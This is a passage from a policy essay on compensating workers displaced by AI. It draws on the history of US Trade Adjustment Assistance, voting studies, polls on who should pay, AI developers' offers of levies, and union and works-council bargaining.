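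Even if agents pay for severance through lower wages, the insurer still has to hand over $20,000 when it dismisses one of them, and this can change its decision. Parsons shows that the deterrent is usually smaller than the payment itself, because a firm that pays now avoids having to pay later. If q is the chance that the agent will quit before next year, p the chance that the insurer would otherwise dismiss an agent who stayed, and a dollar next year is worth 95 cents today, a payment of B deters the layoff as much as a simple cost of

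B × [1 − 0.95(1 − q)p].

Suppose one agent in ten quits each year. If the insurer thinks there is a 10% chance it will dismiss the agent next year anyway, the $20,000 severance payment discourages dismissal now as much as an $18,300 cost would. If AI raises that chance to 80%, the equivalent cost falls to $6,300. Severance therefore delays a layoff least when the job is clearly about to disappear, although the agent still receives the full amount.

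The evidence on whether later tax bills deter layoffs is mixed. Duggan and colleagues found that experience rating, which raises a firm's unemployment insurance tax after it lays off workers, reduced job cuts in a slump, but Johnston found little evidence of this in Florida. A firm that must cut costs immediately to survive cannot keep workers on to avoid a tax it will owe next year.

The harm a charge does also depends on its timing. Johnston found that the average unemployment tax bill per worker lags the unemployment rate by about two years, and that it rose by 70% after the 2007 recession, just as firms might have started hiring again. Johnston (*The unemployment insurance tax hangover*, American Economic Association, 2021) suggests that states build up larger funds in good times so that they need smaller tax increases after a downturn. Weinberg's plan to collect a surcharge now and decide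 later how to spend it would likewise build up a fund for displaced workers in advance.

Who owes the money matters most clearly when a company goes bankrupt. The government can back a benefit it finances with the full credit of the United States, as The Cato Review of Business & Government (1988) noted in comparing public benefits with those that employers must provide. A worker owed severance has a claim only on the employer. Bankruptcy law currently ranks up to $17,150 per worker in unpaid wages and severance ahead of ordinary debts, but lenders with a claim on the company's property are usually paid first.

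If employers owed 150 agents $20,000 each in severance, and 15 of those agents worked for firms that failed with nothing left, those 15 would lose the full amount. Their wages might also have been lower because of the severance requirement, in which case they would have paid for protection they didn't receive. A shared fund would spread the $300,000 loss over all contributing employers, and a public guarantee would spread it over taxpayers.

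## Compensation and public consent to AI

Governments compensate displaced workers partly to make up their losses and partly to win acceptance for the change that displaced them. For 60 years, the United States tried to use compensation to win acceptance for freer trade. That record is the best guide to whether compensation could make AI more acceptable, but taxpayers funded the help throughout, so it cannot show whether it matters who pays.

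### The 1962 bargain

American unions largely supported freer trade after the Second World War, when the country's factories had few foreign rivals. In 1962, President Kennedy asked Congress for the power to cut tariffs, and union leaders backed the request in return for aid to workers who lost jobs to imports. Kennedy said these workers "should not be required to bear the full brunt of the impact". The new law promised them up to 75% of their old wage for a year, counting unemployment insurance, and another 26 weeks if they trained.

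Trade talks under the new law ended in 1967 with cuts of about a third in industrial tariffs, but no worker received the promised help until late 1969. By the early 1970s the AFL-CIO, the main union federation, was supporting a bill to cap imports. Unions had begun to call the assistance "burial insurance" because they saw it as a paltry substitute for protecting jobs, Leibenluft explains. According to an expert assessment from 1971, the programme had "failed to neutralize resistance to a liberal trade policy".

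Higher payments and faster approvals might have addressed part of the unions' complaint, but they could not have satisfied workers who wanted to keep their jobs.

### Votes and trade layoffs

In *Costly jobs* (2011), the political scientist Yotam Margalit tested whether compensation softens the political reaction to job losses. He matched all 22,287 petitions for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) from 1996 to 2004, covering 2.1 million workers, with layoffs and presidential votes in 3,111 counties.

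George W. Bush lost about 180,000 votes in 2004 because of job losses to foreign competition, or one vote for every 7.1 jobs, according to *Punishing Presidents at the polls could be on the increase* (2011), Cambridge University Press's announcement of Margalit's study. Nationally, he lost about 0.2 percentage points, roughly what he would have lost from a half-point rise in unemployment. But Good Authority, a political science site, quotes Margalit's finding that support fell by more than 4 points in the hardest-hit counties. In Wisconsin, which Bush narrowly lost, the effect was larger than the swing he needed to win the state.

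Bush lost fewer votes where officials had approved help for a larger share of the affected workers. Nationally, however, the layoffs had lost him 0.2 points, so compensation could not have won back more than that.

Voters also reacted more strongly when jobs went abroad than when they disappeared for other reasons. Margalit's explanation is that voters can easily blame a foreign country for offshoring. They may also be able to blame AI job losses on the handful of well-known companies that develop the leading models. Even so, at one vote for every 7.1 jobs, the 142,393 job cuts that employers attributed to AI from January to November 2026 would lose an incumbent only about 20,000 votes. If AI becomes a major election issue soon, it will probably be because people fear losing their jobs, and most of those people will never receive compensation.

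### Demands for tariffs

Assistance to displaced workers might also reduce pressure to stop the change that displaces them. In 1976, American shoemakers asked President Ford for protection from imports, and five of the six members of the trade commission recommended tariffs or quotas. Ford refused and told officials to speed up Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) for the industry's workers instead.

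Kim and Pelc (2021), in *The Politics of Trade Adjustment Versus Trade Protection*, use this episode to introduce a study of whether assistance and tariffs are substitutes. They mapped 25 years of requests for tariff relief and found fewer requests from counties where more TAA petitions had succeeded, after controlling for the size of the trade shock. The pattern also held within the steel industry, which often asks for tariffs. Refused petitions had no such effect, which suggests that the help itself mattered, not just applying for it.

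Successful petitions also benefited Democratic candidates. Melinda Ritchie and Hye Young You similarly found in *Trump and trade* that Donald Trump, who campaigned against free trade, did worse in the 2016 primary and general elections in counties with higher petition approval rates. Leibenluft describes the differences as statistically significant but modest.

An earlier paper, *How responsive is Trade Adjustment Assistance?* (Kim and Pelc, 2020), examines how far the programme expanded where imports rose. The programme responded less in the 2000s than in the 1990s, and the areas where it responded least were more likely to shift towards Trump. The paper measures responsiveness as the share of workers covered by petitions divided by the area's exposure to imports. Across counties, a one-unit rise in this ratio went with a Republican vote share 0.2 to 0.4 points lower. Across local labour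 markets, after adjusting for demographics, the difference was 0.1 to 0.2 points and hard to distinguish from zero.

### Why counties with more approvals may differ

These comparisons cannot prove that assistance changed votes. Strong unions file petitions and also encourage members to vote Democratic, so they could explain why a county has both many approvals and few Trump voters. *Trade Competition and Worker Compensation* finds that petitions depend largely on legislators' attitudes to the programme. A district whose representative opposes TAA may therefore produce fewer petitions and more Republican votes, regardless of what the programme does for workers.

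Politics may also have influenced the officials' decisions. Between 1980 and 2005, when the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the chance of approval fell by about 10% in states that voted Democratic. Margalit checked whether officials had refused more petitions in Democratic-leaning counties and concluded that this did not explain the results.

*Free Trade Attitudes and the Vote* (Hertling and Bisbee, 2023) found much less effect among individual voters, using a survey that questioned 5,900 adults repeatedly between 2011 and 2020. People exposed to more trade-related layoffs became more protectionist, but this had little or no relationship to how they voted for president, even in 2016. Party loyalty may outweigh views on trade. The study didn't directly test compensation, but if layoffs hardly changed votes, compensation had little effect on votes to offset.

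### The cost of slow decisions

Balcazar and Lee (2025), in *Bureaucratic Constraints on Supporting International Integration*, avoid much of this difficulty by using the near-random assignment of petitions to investigators, as Hyman did when studying earnings. Some investigators were consistently slower than others, so some counties waited longer for reasons unrelated to local politics. In 2009, decisions took an average of 153 days, although the legal limit was 40.

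The sample covered 56,777 petitions and 192 investigators. In the quarter of counties with the strongest unions, about 100 days of extra delay raised the Republican share of the 2016 presidential vote by 2.8 points from 2008 and 3 points from 2012. The effect was similar whether officials eventually approved or refused the petitions. In separate survey data, about 72 days of extra delay raised union members' disapproval of the president by 4.4 points but had no similar effect on other workers.

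Balcazar and Lee attribute the effect to union members telling one another about the wait and then blaming the government. The direction of the effect is credible because the delays were close to random, but its size is harder to accept. In a county that casts 50,000 votes, 2.8 points is 1,400 votes, while the average petition in Margalit's data covered only about 95 workers. News of the delay would have to influence many people who never applied.

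The result weakens the case for an AI compensation programme that investigates the cause of each layoff. The investigations might save money by excluding some workers, but if they take a long time, the programme could lose the goodwill it was meant to create, even among workers it eventually pays. This risk is greatest where unions or online groups quickly spread news of delays.

### What people say about AI and who should pay

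Some pollsters have asked more specific questions than whether people fear job losses from AI. The polls about payment are from 2017, well before modern chatbots, so they show how the public divided on the principle but may not describe opinion now.

| Poll of US adults | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, carried out in 2024 and published in 2025 | How will AI affect the number of American jobs over the next 20 years? | 64% fewer jobs, 14% not much difference, 5% more jobs |
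| Reuters/Ipsos, August 2025 | Are you concerned that AI will put too many people out of work permanently? | 71% concerned |
| Pew Research Center, 2017 | Should the government look after workers displaced by machines, even if taxes rise substantially, or should people look after themselves? | 50% government, 49% individuals |
| Gallup and Northeastern University, 2017 | Do you support a universal basic income to help people who lose jobs to AI? | 48% support |
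| Gallup and Northeastern University, 2017, supporters only | Should companies that benefit from AI pay higher taxes to fund it? | 80% yes |
| Gallup and Northeastern University, 2017, supporters only | Would you pay higher personal taxes to fund it? | 46% yes |

The questions are paraphrased, but the differences in their wording matter. Pew's 2017 question did not include the option of companies paying, and the public split evenly. Gallup's question did, and most supporters of a basic income chose that option. Multiplying the percentages shows that about 38% of all adults supported both a basic income and a tax on companies, and 22% supported a basic income and would have paid more tax themselves.

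"Companies that benefit from AI" could mean the developer, the insurer or both, so the answers don't show a preference between them. The question also doesn't mention who would ultimately bear the tax. People who want a company to pay might feel differently if they knew that its customers could bear two thirds of it.

Growing fear of AI may not increase support for compensation. In three survey experiments, the political scientist Baobao Zhang told American workers how automation affects jobs. The information persuaded them that automation threatened jobs but did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade.

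None of the polls in the table varies who would compensate displaced workers, so the claim that people would accept AI more readily if its developers paid is still a guess. Researchers could test it by asking people whether insurers should be free to replace support agents with AI. They would tell one group that developers would compensate the agents, another that the insurer would, another that taxpayers would, and a fourth nothing about compensation.

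Evidence from trade suggests that a targeted programme might win more support than a general one. *The Multisided Threat to Free Trade* (Ehrlich and Gahagan, 2023) reviews research in which people who thought trade would hurt their jobs liked Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) even more than general compensation programmes. The fairest and simplest programme, which would help all displaced workers equally, may therefore reassure fewer of the people who are afraid of AI.

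Ehrlich and Gahagan also argue that compensation cannot persuade people whose objections are not about their own jobs. Some oppose trade because of working conditions abroad, and others because they distrust foreign influence. People likewise object to AI over safety, privacy, the use of artists' work or its electricity consumption. Severance for the insurer's agents would not address any of these concerns.

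### Why developers say they would pay

Leading developers have accepted in principle that they should contribute. In its June 2026 framework, Anthropic wrote that it was "ready and willing to pay our fair share" and that AI companies would have an obligation to share transformative returns. The framework lists taxes on AI use, measured by tokens, computing power or revenue, as possible funding sources. But Anthropic says it is not yet ready to advocate any of these taxes, and it places them in the tier for unemployment above its historical peak.

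Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has gone further and suggested the 3% levy, which he called a reasonable solution even though it was not in his economic interest. Osmonbekov reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met Bernie Sanders in June 2026 to discuss a public stake in the company and agreed that the public should have one. Neither company told Fortune whether it supported the taxes and public ownership schemes then before Congress.

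Developers may be sincere, but they also have practical reasons to prefer a levy to limits on what they can sell. A 3% levy would take at most $30,000 of the $1 million a year the developer earns from the insurer, whereas a rule requiring the insurer to keep its agents could cost the developer most of that income. In September 2026, California took a small step toward such a rule with a law requiring businesses to provide a human customer service representative within 15 minutes of a request.

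Anthropic wants any rules that slow displacement to apply to every firm, because a company that slows down alone loses the market to its rivals. The same argument applies to compensating displaced workers, since a developer that taxed itself would have to absorb the cost or charge more than its competitors. A developer's promise to pay therefore means little until the law requires all developers to pay.

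### When payment buys permission

Critics of such offers worry that a company that pays for the harm it causes will gain political protection. The 1998 American tobacco settlement illustrates this risk. The largest cigarette makers agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years, with annual payments that rise and fall with cigarette sales. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before appealing a verdict over "light" cigarettes. The company warned that it might miss its next payment to the states, and more than 30 state attorneys general supported a smaller bond.

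A fund that depended on AI revenue could create the same conflict. If a state paid for unemployment benefits with a levy on tokens, a rule limiting AI use in call centres would cut the fund's income. Public ownership would worsen the conflict, because under Sanders's bill the public would own half of the profit the developer makes from replacing the insurer's agents. Congress could reduce the problem by paying benefits from general revenue and sending the levy to the Treasury, so that no programme for workers depended on AI sales.

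A developer that makes a voluntary contribution can choose the recipient, the purpose and when the money stops, whereas one that pays a tax has no more formal say over the spending than any other taxpayer. RAISE US, for example, publishes research on AI and jobs while partnered with Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. These partnerships do not make its research wrong, but a public body with its own funding would be better placed to judge whether developers owed more.

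Leibenluft raises a different objection, that compensation can become an excuse for not preventing job losses. Politicians pointed to TAA while avoiding trade measures that might have saved jobs, including special safeguards against surges of Chinese imports. Nobody can know whether they would have used the safeguards if TAA had not existed. Still, Leibenluft concludes that help for displaced workers is most likely to succeed, economically and politically, when it is not the only response.

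### A say in the decision

Workers can also consent to a change by taking part in the decision, and compensation does not always replace that role. Dockworkers on the Atlantic coast receive container royalties, which were introduced to compensate them for work lost to containerization, but they still went on strike for three days in October 2024 over pay and automation. The contract they approved in 2025 raised wages by about 62% over six years and required employers that introduce new semi-automated equipment to add jobs. The dockworkers could demand both higher pay and control over automation because a strike closes ports.

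Unions can also negotiate compensation before workers are displaced. In Las Vegas, the Culinary Workers Union negotiated contracts in 2023 that give workers who lose their jobs to technology $2,000 for each year of service and require employers to warn the union before introducing it. The employer still has to agree that technology ended the job, but the union can challenge its account through the grievance procedure. The insurer's agents would have nobody to do this for them.

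Few American workers have such a union, so legislators would have to give most of them a voice by other means. German law gives employees the right to elect a works council to represent them at their workplace. Employers must tell the council in good time about plans to use AI, and since 2021 the council has been able to bring in an outside expert at the employer's expense to assess those plans. A company with more than 20 employees must also negotiate with the council before large layoffs.

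If the insurer were German, the council could not stop it from replacing the 100 agents. It could propose retraining, a slower timetable or moves to the claims department, and it could take the dispute to an arbitration board that can impose compensation. Negotiations often start from half a month's pay for each year of service, which would give an agent with two years' service about $3,750. That is far less than an agent might lose, so the right to be consulted cannot replace public benefits. The right is valuable because it forces the insurer to consider alternatives while it can still change its plans.

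Leibenluft argues that stronger bargaining power would press companies to find alternatives to layoffs and make assistance work better. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) celebrated the state's new AI laws in September, but the AFL-CIO's president, Liz Shuler, said workers were still a long way from having a say in how employers use AI. Several of those laws protect workers by limiting employer actions such as replacing university faculty with AI or dismissing people without human oversight, but they don't give workers a role in making those decisions.

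Giving workers a voice also has limits, because a works council or union represents people who already have jobs and may protect them at the expense of people who do not. The Pacific dockworkers' agreement did this to casual workers. The insurer's agents could accept a deal that gave each of them generous severance and left every future vacancy to the software. Applicants for the 50 empty posts and agents at a rival that lost customers would not be part of the negotiations. Only a legislature can weigh their interests against those of the insurer's staff and policyholders.
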